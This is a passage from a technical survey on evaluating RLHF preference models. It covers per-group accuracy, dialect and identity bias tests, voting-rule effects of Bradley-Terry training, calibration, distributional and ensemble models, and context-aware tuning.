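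Representing a company policy is a reasonable goal for a preference model, and it changes what the tests should measure. The developer would check that the scores reflect every part of the policy, and would treat disagreement between raters as a sign that the policy is unclear. The developer should also describe the model as representing a company policy, not human preferences, and would have to ask users separately whether they accept that policy.

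### The cost of meeting the standard

In his Interconnects post, Lambert suggests that a better preference model could lower benchmark results while reducing harm to historically underrepresented groups. He gives no measurements of either effect. He also mentions that John Schulman, then at OpenAI, had said he tried some techniques of this kind without success.

Faithfulness can slow training, because a policy learns slowly through reinforcement learning when scores are close together. A developer could use one preference model to measure preferences and another to train the policy. Both would then need testing, because good results from the first wouldn't show how the second affects the policy.

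Testing alone doesn't lower performance, since checking a model's accuracy for each group leaves the model unchanged. It does take time and money, as Jacobs and Wallach concede. Performance suffers only if the developer changes the model in response to the results, and the developer can then measure the loss and decide whether to accept it.

### Who chooses the population and the values

Developers who combine many people's preferences implicitly choose a voting rule. Tan and colleagues cite a proof that pooling raters' comparisons in RLHF is equivalent to the Borda count, which ranks options by how often raters prefer them to the other options.

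Suppose 60 raters rank three responses X, Y, Z from best to worst, while 40 rank them Y, Z, X, and everyone compares every pair. X wins 60 percent of its comparisons with Y and 60 percent with Z. Y wins 40 percent of its comparisons with X and all of its comparisons with Z, so it wins 70 percent overall. A Bradley-Terry model trained on these comparisons scores Y highest, even though most raters prefer X to Y. A developer who wants the response that beats every other by majority vote would need a different rule.

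Giving every rater equal weight can also cause harm. Tan and colleagues warn that if most raters fail to notice antisemitic tropes, a system trained on their judgments will almost certainly cause harm. A developer could give Jewish raters more weight on this question, but would have to justify that choice and decide where else to do the same.

Developers have to make these choices themselves, because testing can't settle them. If they don't, the model will represent whoever the labeling company happened to hire, which doesn't make it neutral. Wallach and colleagues note that the choice of population traditionally falls outside the four levels of measurement, although it strongly affects what the results mean. Developers should therefore state their chosen population openly alongside their definition, so that patients, users or community groups can challenge it before the developer pays for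 any comparisons.

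## Testing whose preferences the model represents

Once a developer has said whom a preference model should represent, the most direct way to check whether it does is to measure its accuracy separately for each group of raters. The developer can also compare the model's scores with each group's answers to opinion surveys, or change only the dialect of a text or the identity of a person in it and see whether the score changes.

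### Accuracy for each group of raters

To measure accuracy by group, a developer collects comparisons from people whose backgrounds are recorded, divides the comparisons by the people's country, age, religion or another trait, and calculates the model's accuracy for each group. OpenAI did a basic version of this when it tested InstructGPT's preference models on held-out raters, but it had hired all the raters itself.

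This test requires knowing who made each choice, which much preference data doesn't show. Two public datasets include this information. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,500 people born in 75 countries answered questions about their backgrounds and values, then talked to 21 language models and rated the responses on a sliding scale. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces Community Alignment, whose raters come from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The table gives that paper's comparison of both datasets with HH-RLHF.

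| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per rater | unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | at least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

PRISM's participants chose their own topics, which makes accuracy gaps between groups hard to interpret. For example, older people talked more about elections and travel. If a preference model is bad at judging answers about elections, it will be less accurate for older people, even if it is just as bad for anyone else who asks about elections. Community Alignment's shared prompts avoid this problem.

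Groups can also have different accuracy ceilings. If the people in one group split 90/10 on a typical pair and those in another split 70/30, the best possible model will be 20 points less accurate for the second group, so that gap isn't evidence of favouritism. Developers should compare each group's accuracy with that group's own ceiling, which requires several raters from the group on every prompt to estimate.

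Small gaps take a lot of data to detect. Suppose a model is 70 percent accurate for one group and 65 percent for another. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent significance level, a developer needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.05² ≈ 1,370

independent comparisons from each group. The 1.96 corresponds to the significance level, the 0.84 to the 80 percent chance of detection, and the 0.05 is the gap itself. A gap of ten points, 70 against 60, needs only about 350.

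The 1,370 comparisons should be independent, which is hard to achieve when each rater supplies many of them. At Community Alignment's median of 67 comparisons per rater, 21 people could supply them all, but that is too few people to represent Brazil. A model that misjudges one of a person's choices is also more likely to misjudge the others. If the correlation between any two results from the same rater is 0.05, the requirement grows by a factor of 1 + 66 × 0.05 = 4.3, to about 5,900 comparisons from 88 people. Testing many groups also adds false alarms. Ten groups make 45 pairs, and about two of those would show a significant gap by chance.

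Preferences also vary within a country. Zhang and colleagues had the polling company YouGov survey 15,000 people in the same five countries, with a nationally representative sample in each. Participants chose between responses selected to express different values, such as religious tradition or secular reason. In every country, a substantial share of people fell into each of the four combinations of values that the study measured. A model could therefore be accurate for Brazilians on average but inaccurate for religious Brazilians, and a developer would need enough comparisons from religious Brazilians to find out.

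The responses in the test matter as much as the raters. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, almost all the answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, which matched the preferences of only 41 percent of the people surveyed. Developers usually ask raters to choose between responses sampled from such models. On average, only 15 percent of sets of four responses from the same model included one that expressed traditional values. Suppose a user writes about a death in the family and all four responses offer secular comfort. A religious rater and a secular one may well choose the same response, and the preference model will then look equally accurate for both.

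When Zhang and colleagues asked one model to write four responses that "represent diverse values", the share of sets with a traditional response rose to 60 percent. They used this method to build Community Alignment. The percentages in these experiments are approximate because a language model classified the values, and it agreed with hand-made labels 80 to 91 percent of the time.

### Comparing scores with survey answers

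Pollsters have already asked many groups what they think, and Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, used their data to test seven open preference models. The main source was OpinionQA, which has 493 questions from Pew Research surveys and the answers of 60 groups of Americans. The preference model scores each possible answer as if it were a response to a prompt. Yang then turns the scores into shares that add up to one:

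share of an answer = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all the answers

This is the Bradley-Terry formula extended to more than two options. For answers with a natural order, such as "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", Yang compares the model's shares with a group's using

alignment = 1 − distance / (number of answers − 1)

and averages the result over all the questions. The distance is the average number of steps along the answer scale that people would have to move to turn one set of shares into the other.

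Suppose a group splits 40/30/20/10 over four ordered answers and the model's shares are 10/20/30/40. The distance is one step, so the alignment is 0.67, even though the model leans the opposite way. A model that gives every answer the same score gets 0.83. High values on this measure can therefore be weak evidence that the model represents the group's preferences.

How well a model matched people overall depended mostly on the model. On questions built from PRISM, for which Yang used a different distance measure, the match with all respondents ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. But the models tended to match the same groups better. On OpinionQA, the average rank correlation between models was 0.67 over all groups and 0.91 for income groups, though only 0.05 for citizenship. The models matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best, and did worse for some religious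 groups and for people with more extreme political views.

Some of this pattern may come from the measure. A model that scores every answer equally would have a similarity of only 0.63 to a group that splits 70/20/10/0, compared with 0.83 to the more divided group. It would appear to represent the divided group better despite having no opinions, and any two models with nearly equal scores across answers would seem to favour the same groups. Reporting the result for an equal-scoring model alongside those for the real models would show how much of the pattern remains after accounting for this effect.

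Yang also tried to steer the models towards particular groups by prompting. One kind of prompt added a short description, such as "I was born as a female". Another told the model to answer as a member of the group, and a third opened with a survey question about the trait and its answer. The effects were statistically significant but small (effect sizes between 0.06 and 0.15), and most of the models matched the target group better without the prompts. In a separate test of stereotypes, steering made two of five models more likely to reward the stereotype and one less likely.

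So telling a standard preference model who the user is probably won't make it representative. But the seven models date from around 2023, and newer ones built for personalisation are trained to use this information.

Survey answers also differ from preferences between responses. Someone who opposes abortion may still want a chatbot to explain both sides. In PRISM, the qualities that people called important in advance correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing a response. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the topic, the model or the design of the task may have weakened the correlation. A poor match with a group's survey answers is a good reason to collect comparisons from that group, but it doesn't prove that the model misrepresents which responses they prefer.

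### Changing only the dialect

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 preference models for bias against African American Language (AAL), a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. They took 1,843 comparisons from RewardBench, leaving out those with code, and translated the prompts and both responses into AAL using rules for grammar and spelling. They assumed that the better response was still better after translation.

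All 17 models were less accurate on the African American Language (AAL) versions, by four points on average and seven at most. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one comparison, the prompt asked for the PIN of the user's partner's iPhone. One model correctly scored the refusal higher in mainstream English, but in AAL it gave the higher score to the response that revealed a PIN. Because each model judges the same comparisons in both dialects, this test needs less data than one with two separate groups of raters.

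Mire and colleagues also checked whether the models gave AAL texts lower scores in general. On the translated responses, every model scored mainstream English higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. But on 2,365 pairs of texts, mostly from social media, that people had written or translated, nine models scored AAL significantly higher, six scored mainstream English higher, and two showed no significant difference.

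The low scores may partly reflect awkward translation. AAL-speaking students who rated texts with the spelling rules applied gave an average of 4.69 out of 5 for preserving the meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. The human-written texts aren't a clean test either, because they had no prompts and read little like chatbot answers. A useful control would be to change mainstream English in equally odd ways that don't resemble any dialect. If accuracy also fell by four points on those texts, the models would be sensitive to unusual text in general. AAL speakers would still get worse results, but the remedy might be different.

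The models also scored mainstream responses higher when the prompt was in AAL, which isn't necessarily a failure of representation. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. Other AAL speakers may feel differently, so developers would have to ask them. The loss of accuracy is easier to criticize, since no group benefits when a model misjudges content because of its dialect.

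### Changing only the identity

*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026, first released as *Misaligned by Reward*) reports similar tests for gender, race, religion and profession on 27 models, five of which it studies closely. One test, Winogender, uses 240 pairs of sentences that are identical except for a male or female pronoun. An unbiased model should score each version higher about half the time. Skywork-8B scored the male version higher in 73 percent of pairs, while Eurus-RM-7B scored the female version higher in 65 percent. ArmoRM-8B was almost exactly even.

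ArmoRM-8B looked much worse on StereoSet, which pairs a stereotypical continuation of a text with one that contradicts the stereotype. It scored the stereotypical continuation higher in about two thirds of the gender pairs, more often than any of the other four models. A developer who had used only the pronoun test would have concluded that it was unbiased.

Averages can hide bias as well. Converted into percentages, Skywork-8B's StereoSet results look like this:

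| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Anti-stereotypical text scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | 36% |
| Profession | 827 | 42% |
| Race | 976 | 57% |
| Religion | 78 | 60% |
| All | 2,123 | 49% |

The overall figure of 49 percent looks neutral only because the model's tendencies on race and religion offset those on gender and profession. Most of the other models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied closely show the same split. Scores on the original RewardBench don't reveal it. Across 24 models, higher RewardBench scores went with avoiding racial stereotypes (a correlation of 0.56) but not gender stereotypes (−0.37, not statistically significant). Much of the correlation for race came from differences between families of base models.

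A model can also avoid stereotypes by preferring irrelevant text. InternLM2-7B avoided stereotypes the most of the five models, but in 56 percent of pairs it scored an irrelevant sentence above a stereotypical one that fitted the context. When the researchers added an instruction to continue the text, that share fell to 13 percent. A similar instruction changed between 9 and 32 percent of the models' decisions on pronouns and reduced Skywork-8B's preference for the male version from 73 to 61 percent. Developers should therefore repeat these tests with several prompts, including one in the format they use in training.

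Matched texts, which differ only in whom they mention, show whether a model treats mentions of different people alike, but not whether it reflects what those people want. For example, a model could give the same score to a text with male pronouns and its match with female pronouns, even if it had learned nothing from women's choices.

### How one score combines many raters

Comparisons from every group usually train a single model, which gives each response one score. In the earlier example, 60 raters rank three responses X, Y, Z from best to worst, and 40 rank them Y, Z, X. The model scores Y highest because Y wins 70 percent of its comparisons and X wins 60 percent.

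This follows from the training loss. A small increase in a response's score changes the loss in proportion to the response's predicted wins minus its actual wins, so at the minimum, predicted and actual wins must be equal for every response. In this example, that means Y scores about 0.31 above X, and Z about 1.24 below X.

| Comparison | Raters who agree | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| X is better than Y | 60% | 42% |
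| X is better than Z | 60% | 78% |
| Y is better than Z | 100% | 82% |

Each response has the right total number of wins, but all three predictions are wrong. Z affects the outcome even though nobody ranks it first. If the developer had left Z out, X would have won 60 to 40.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by their Borda count, or average win rate, whatever mix of raters supplies the choices. The proof assumes unlimited data, a model that can assign any scores, and pairs drawn uniformly at random.

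Real datasets rarely contain every pair equally often, and the imbalance can change which response wins. In the example, X overtakes Y once X and Y are compared more than twice as often as either other pair. A policy that rarely generates Z would produce such data. The developer's choice of which responses to compare is therefore part of the voting rule.

Raters can also try to exploit the rule. If the 60 who prefer X pretended to like Z more than Y, Y's win rate would drop to 40 percent and X would come first. Dai and Fleisig consider such tactics a less pressing concern in RLHF than in elections because there are so many possible responses (*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, 2024).

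### Whether Y is an error or a compromise

Dai and Fleisig divide the training of a preference model into two problems: predicting people's preferences about new responses, and deciding what to do when people disagree. They argue that researchers have worked almost exclusively on the first. For the second, they turn to social choice theory, which studies how groups can combine individual preferences.

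Y is the wrong choice by one standard from that theory, Condorcet consistency. This standard requires a voting rule to pick any option that beats every other option by majority vote. X beats both Y and Z by 60 to 40, so X should win.

Another standard, distortion, asks how much benefit people could lose because the rule sees their rankings but not the strength of their preferences. Suppose each rater values a response between 0 and 1:

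| | Majority's value for X | Majority's value for Y | Minority's value for X | Minority's value for Y | Average for X | Average for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Case 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.46 |

In the first case, Y is a good compromise because it is only slightly worse for the majority and spares the minority a response they can't stand. In the second, Y is much worse for the majority and only slightly better for the minority. Both cases produce exactly the same choices, so no method that uses only those choices can tell them apart. Dai and Fleisig adapt the Condorcet standard for preference models by comparing average rewards instead of counting how many people prefer each response. Their version would rank Y first in the first case and X first in the second.

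Siththaranjan and colleagues describe how the Borda count can miss a minority's strong preferences. In their hypothetical example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on choices by its mostly high-income customers, most of whom prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less. Suppose mentioning it makes an answer one point worse for 80 of every 100 students and ten points better for the other 20. Mentioning the grant then helps by 1.2 points on average but loses the vote by 80 to 20.

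The researchers prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone. They also show that the two rankings agree if people's departures from the average have the same spread for every response. This may be roughly true of differences in taste about phrasing, but it clearly isn't true of the Pell Grant. However, they also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

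Ratings on a scale, like PRISM's, give some evidence of how strong a person's preferences are. But two people may use the scale differently, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings are harder to compare between people than rankings are.

Testing accuracy by group doesn't determine which response a model should rank first. Suppose 60 percent of people rank three responses X, Y, Z from best to worst, and the other 40 percent rank them Y, Z, X. A model that ranks them Y, X, Z gets 67 percent of comparisons right for both groups. A model that ranks them X, Y, Z gets 100 percent right for the majority and 33 percent for the minority, which is 73 percent overall. The first model treats the groups equally, while the second is more accurate overall and follows majority rule. A developer has to decide which matters more, and the answer can depend on the subject. Equal accuracy is an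 attractive goal for questions of style, but it would be a poor one if the minority preferred answers with false medical claims.

Kirk and colleagues found that average ratings can rise while some people end up worse off. They repeatedly drew groups of US participants, let each group pick its favourite of 21 language models, and checked how other participants had rated that model. Models chosen by groups of 100 white participants were rated higher across the whole population than models chosen by representative groups of 100, but lower by non-white participants. No single model would have satisfied most people. Even the most popular one, shown alongside three others at random, would have been the first choice of only 45 percent of US participants.

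## Testing whether the model knows when people disagree

If 70 of 100 raters would choose response A over response B, a preference model's scores should imply a probability of about 0.70 that a rater prefers A. Held-out accuracy doesn't measure this, so developers have to test the probabilities directly. They also need to find out why a model is unsure.

### Three reasons for a prediction near 50 percent

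A prediction near 0.5 can mean that raters find the responses about equally good, that they hold firm but opposed views, or that the model has too little data. *What a Calibrated Probability Hides* (Li, Song et al., 2026) illustrates the first two with Van Gogh's *Starry Night Over the Rhône*. In one imagined population, half the viewers feel content and half feel sad. In another, every viewer is torn between the two feelings. A prediction of 50/50 is correct for both, but knowing how a viewer interprets the painting would improve the prediction only in the first population.

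Different kinds of data tell the three causes apart:

| Cause | One person judges the pair again | Many people judge the pair | The developer retrains the model on fresh comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters are indifferent or torn | Often switches or calls a tie | About 50/50 | Every version predicts about 0.5 |
| Raters hold opposed views | Repeats the same choice | About 50/50 | Every version predicts about 0.5 |
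| The model has too little data | Either | Any split, such as 90/10 | Predictions vary widely |

Repeat labels can also measure a mixture of the first two causes. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated 68 percent of their choices after three days. On a pair that splits 50/50, that rate would fit a population where half the raters choose A 80 percent of the time and the other half choose it 20 percent of the time, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. In general, for a given pair,

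variance between people = (agreement with oneself − agreement with others) / 2

where the variance is in each person's probability of choosing A. Here it is (0.68 − 0.50) / 2 = 0.09. People who remember their first answer will look more decided than they are, so the second round shouldn't follow too soon.

### What divides raters

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets with several raters per pair. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs and could call a tie or say whether their preference was slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, which has 12,000 pairs, three to five people rated each response from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a pair as diverging if raters favoured opposite responses and at least one had a significant preference. By this definition, 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2 diverged. In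 11 percent of MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs, raters had significant preferences for opposite responses, so indifference can't explain their disagreement.

HelpSteer2's original release left out the pairs with high disagreement, so a developer who tested a preference model on it would have learned little about how the model treats divided opinion.

Three of the researchers then read 50 diverging pairs from each dataset to find the causes. They linked 38 percent of the MultiPref cases and 44 percent of the HelpSteer2 cases to response length. In one pair, the question is whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the responses are 356 and 53 words long. Ambiguous prompts contributed to about a fifth of cases, and errors to 14 percent in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste,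 not mistakes. That is plausible, but they inferred the causes from the texts. Having the same raters label the pairs again would show how many of them consistently prefer short answers.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A preference model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often raters choose each response. Among comparisons where it gives a response a 70 percent chance of being chosen, raters should choose that response 70 percent of the time.

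To draw a reliability diagram, a developer sorts the predictions into bins, often ten, and plots the observed frequency in each bin against the average prediction. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points fall below it. The expected calibration error is the average distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its number of comparisons. Each bin needs plenty of data, because even with 200 comparisons in the bin at 0.70, chance alone typically moves the observed frequency by about three percentage points.

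The Brier score judges each prediction separately. It is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the rater chooses A and 0 otherwise, so lower is better. If the model predicts p and the true share of raters who choose A is q, the expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term comes from the raters' disagreement, and no model can reduce it, much like the ceiling on accuracy. The second is the penalty for predicting the wrong split. On a prompt where raters split 70/30, three predictions compare like this:

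| Predicted probability of A | Expected accuracy | Expected Brier score | Expected training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% (by coin flip) | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.99 | 70% | 0.29 | 1.39 |

The models that predict 0.70 and 0.99 are equally accurate, but the one that predicts 0.99 is overconfident and has a worse Brier score than a model that always predicts 0.50. The training loss penalizes this overconfidence even more.

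A model can be well calibrated without being able to tell divisive pairs from easy ones. If raters split 90/10 on half the pairs in a test set and 50/50 on the rest, a model that always gives the more popular response a probability of 0.70 is perfectly calibrated, because 70 is the average of 90 and 50. Its expected Brier score is 0.21, while a model that predicts 0.90 on the easy pairs and 0.50 on the divisive ones gets 0.17 (lower is better). Developers should therefore report both calibration and the Brier score.

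### Confidence that an answer is correct

Several recent papers test the calibration of preference models on benchmarks with one correct answer per prompt. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) converts models' scores for the four responses to each RewardBench 2 prompt into probabilities that each response is the best. Models with higher benchmark scores tended to be better calibrated. This link was strongest for questions about focus and safety, and weakest for maths and precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that a small error in maths can make an answer completely wrong, so a model's confidence matches its correctness less closely.

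*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a model that predicts probabilities over ordered quality ratings instead of a single score. Its reported calibration error on the original RewardBench is 5.18 percent, compared with 26.72 percent for the baseline.

*WildReward* (2026) reports an error of only 2.76 percent on RM-Bench, another benchmark for preference models, after adjusting its model's confidence with

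confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × score gap + b)))

The researchers chose a and b using half the data and measured calibration on the other half. This corrects general overconfidence with little effort, but it applies the same correction to every pair. If a model predicts 0.99 both where raters are unanimous and where they split 70/30, the adjustment can only move both predictions to about 0.85. The model would then pass the calibration test even though its predictions don't distinguish divisive pairs from unanimous ones.

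These benchmarks also can't test whether a model knows when people disagree, because each prompt has one verified answer. An ideal model would always be certain, so any doubt reflects the model's own limitations. A model could be well calibrated on such questions and still give a 0.99 probability that raters will prefer one response on a question of taste that splits them evenly.

Testing whether a model knows when people disagree requires several raters per pair. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) uses such data in one method for training language models as judges, with the share of raters who prefer a response as the target. Its other method rewards the judge according to the Brier score or the logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. Both rewards are highest on average when the judge states the true share, so in principle a developer could use this method with only one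 label per pair. Checking the judge's probabilities on individual pairs would still require many labels for each pair.

### Questions with several right answers

RewardBench 2 tests one kind of uncertainty directly. Its Ties section has 102 prompts, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", that have several equally good answers. It tests whether a preference model scores every correct answer higher than every wrong one, and whether the gap between the correct and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers. The Ties score is a weighted combination of the two results.

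For example, a model might score red 3.0, green 2.6, violet 2.4 and brown 1.0. Violet, the lowest-scoring correct answer, beats brown by 1.4, and the correct answers differ by at most 0.6, so the model meets both conditions. If red scored 6.0 instead, the model would still rank every correct answer above brown, but the spread among the correct answers would be 3.6. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 3.6 implies that 97 percent of people prefer "red" to "violet". A policy trained with these scores could learn to answer "red" almost every time.

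Results in the table of leading models from Malik and colleagues vary widely:

| Model | Ties | RewardBench 2 average |
|---|---|---|
| LMUnit (Llama 3.1 70B) | 90.6 | 80.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.1 | 79.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3 4B) | 67.4 | 75.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.2 | 75.4 |

The model with the highest average scores more than nine points below LMUnit on Ties. Training data also affects the Ties score. Among Malik and colleagues' preference models based on Qwen 2.5 7B, the best trained on a single dataset scored 62.4, and the best trained on both datasets scored 87.6.

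Coarse scores can make this test easier to pass. Malik and colleagues found that language models acting as judges often gave several responses the same rating on a ten-point scale. A judge that rated every correct colour 8 and every wrong one 2 would easily meet both conditions. More importantly, the test covers only cases where people are indifferent, since hardly anyone minds which colour a chatbot names. A preference model could get full marks on Ties and still be overconfident about whether most people want a long answer or a short one.

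### Models that predict a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues train models that predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single one. Their categorical model assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores, while their mean-and-variance model predicts an average μ and a standard deviation σ. In the second model, the probability that a rater prefers A is

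P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 2.0 and 1.0 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the probability is 0.92. If both standard deviations are 2, it is only 0.64.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested these models on HH-RLHF, where raters judged some comparisons for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, without giving the models labels for which was which. They calculated how much of the variation in scores came from differences between the responses' averages rather than from the spread around each average. For the mean-and-variance model, the share was 89 percent when they trained it on the helpfulness data and 77 percent on the harmlessness data, but only 53 percent on both together. The spread made up more of the variation in the combined data because it reflected the conflict between the two criteria,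 even though that conflict was unlabeled.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the range to capture any hidden influence on a choice, including different values, different instructions and one person's inconsistency, so it doesn't show where a conflict comes from. A wide range can mean that raters disagree with each other or that individual raters are torn. It isn't meant to reflect a lack of data, so it should stay wide however many comparisons the developer adds.

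Their formula also treats a rater's scores for the two responses as independent. But raters might disagree about how good two versions of an answer about abortion are, while nearly all agreeing that one is slightly clearer. Zhang and colleagues allow for a correlation between the scores, based on how often raters call the pair a tie. With average scores of 2.0 and 1.0 and standard deviations of 2, a correlation of 0.9 raises the probability that a rater prefers the higher-scoring response from 0.64 to 0.87.

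Zhang and colleagues then tested whether preference models could identify the divisive pairs. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen divisive pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair that isn't. Random guessing scores 0.5. For models that give each response a single score, they treated a small gap between the two scores as a sign of disagreement.

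| Model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Siththaranjan and colleagues' mean-and-variance model | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Zhang and colleagues' mean-and-variance model | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
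| Categorical model | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The single-score models did slightly worse than guessing, even when they were trained on every rater's label. Two large public preference models scored 0.494 and 0.400 on MultiPref. The new mean-and-variance model was about as accurate as the Bradley-Terry models and better at spotting disagreement. But even with the best score, 0.648, the model ranks about one in three such pairs incorrectly, which is too unreliable for decisions about single prompts.

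Language models acting as judges had a similar problem. On MultiPref, one picked a winner in 73.8 percent of the divisive pairs and 73.1 percent of the pairs where raters agreed on a winner. It recognised some ties, picking a winner in only 42.6 percent of the pairs that most raters had called even.

### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of preference models that score the same responses. If a developer trains each member on a different sample of comparisons, the members should agree where data is plentiful and differ where it is scarce. Predictions of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 have the same average as three predictions of 0.5, but only the first set suggests that more data would help. The developer should compare the members' probabilities or score gaps, because their raw scores can have different zero points.

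If the models in an ensemble share an error, such as overrating long responses, they will agree and still be wrong. If each model's typical error were 1.0 points and shared mistakes accounted for 80 percent of the variance in those errors, the models would differ from their average by only about √0.2 = 0.45 points. Their spread would then understate their typical error by more than half. Adding models trained in the same way wouldn't help. Using different base models, raters or interfaces might make the errors less alike, but agreement still wouldn't prove that the models are right.

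Ensembles can also represent disagreement between people. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), each member represents a different viewpoint. If 70 percent of raters prefer response A to response B, about 70 percent of the members should score A higher. The method doesn't require information about raters' identities or groups. The paper proves that the number of members needed grows at most in inverse proportion to the error a developer will accept, so halving the error might take 20 members instead of 10.

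An ensemble can match how people split on every pair of responses and still be wrong about how they rank the full set. Suppose people are equally likely to rank three responses in any of the six possible orders. Every pair then splits 50/50. An ensemble also splits 50/50 on every pair if half its members rank the responses 1, 2, 3 and the other half rank them 3, 2, 1. But no member puts response 2 first, although a third of the people do. Thies and colleagues use a similar example to prove that calibration on pairs doesn't guarantee calibration on full rankings. To identify groups of people with different preferences, a developer needs rankings of three or more responses, or several choices from each person.

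Li and colleagues try to describe the camps in words. They train a language model to list the beliefs people might hold about a question, estimate how common each one is, and predict how its holders would answer. Given a real answer during training, the model uses Bayes' rule to estimate which belief probably produced it. In the painting example, "sad" counts mostly as evidence about viewers whom the scene reminds of a distant home. On opinion survey questions, this method reduced the error in predicting different groups' answers by 22 to 44 percent compared with the best alternative, depending on the survey and model size. But several lists of beliefs can fit the same answers equally well. The researchers could check whether the model had found the right groups only on artificial data, where they had written the annotators' rules themselves.

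### Acting on uncertainty

The right response to uncertainty depends on its cause. If the model lacks data, the developer can ask for more labels where ensemble members disagree most. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compares this targeted labeling with random labeling on control tasks and checks calibration in both cases. Until the labels arrive, the preference model can abstain and leave the decision to a person or a stronger model. If raters are evenly divided, more labels will mostly confirm the split.

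Zhang and colleagues propose removing divisive prompts from benchmarks that use language models as judges. They used their categorical model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. For 21 of these prompts, some responses complied while others refused, and the judge always preferred compliance. Removing such prompts makes the benchmark fairer to cautious chatbots. But developers need them to test whether a preference model recognizes disagreement, so they should keep them in a separate set.

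Developers can also optimise cautiously by rewarding each response according to a score near the bottom of its predicted range. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a chatbot. A standard preference model trained on the combined HH-RLHF data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1 percent of the prompts. Their categorical model did so for 32.1 percent, but for only 13.4 percent when they used the bottom percentile of each response's range. Its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2 percent.

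The same caution can hurt a minority. In the earlier college-admissions example, mentioning the Pell Grant improves the chatbot's answer on average but makes it one point worse for most students. The bottom percentile of the change in score is therefore a one-point loss, so a cautious developer would train the chatbot to leave the grant out. Asking students about their family's finances first could serve both groups, but the range of scores alone doesn't show that income explains the split.

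## Testing adaptation to users, contexts and new settings

A preference model given a student's family income could score an answer mentioning the Pell Grant higher for low-income students than for others. Such a model would be tunable, meaning that its scores change with the user's stated preferences or circumstances. By contrast, a model transfers well if its judgements hold when only the language, the subject or the source of the responses changes.

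Developers need to test for both stability and adaptability, because a model that ignores context completely will look stable and one that reacts to every detail will look adaptable.

### Reversing the ranking

The clearest test of tunability has the model compare the same two responses to a prompt for two users who should prefer different ones. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) built a test set of 1,000 such cases in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*. In one, the prompt is to write an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response covers nutrition and history, and the other covers the economics of the food industry. The model should prefer the first for a student in a nutrition class and the second for a student preparing for a business competition.

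A model that ignores the context is right about one student and wrong about the other, so it scores 50 percent. Without context, every model in the experiment scored between 49 and 53 percent. The table shows accuracy when the researchers added either a short criterion ("considers the economic impact") or a description of the user's situation.

| Model | With a criterion | With a situation |
|---|---|---|
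| Mistral RM 7B | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% |
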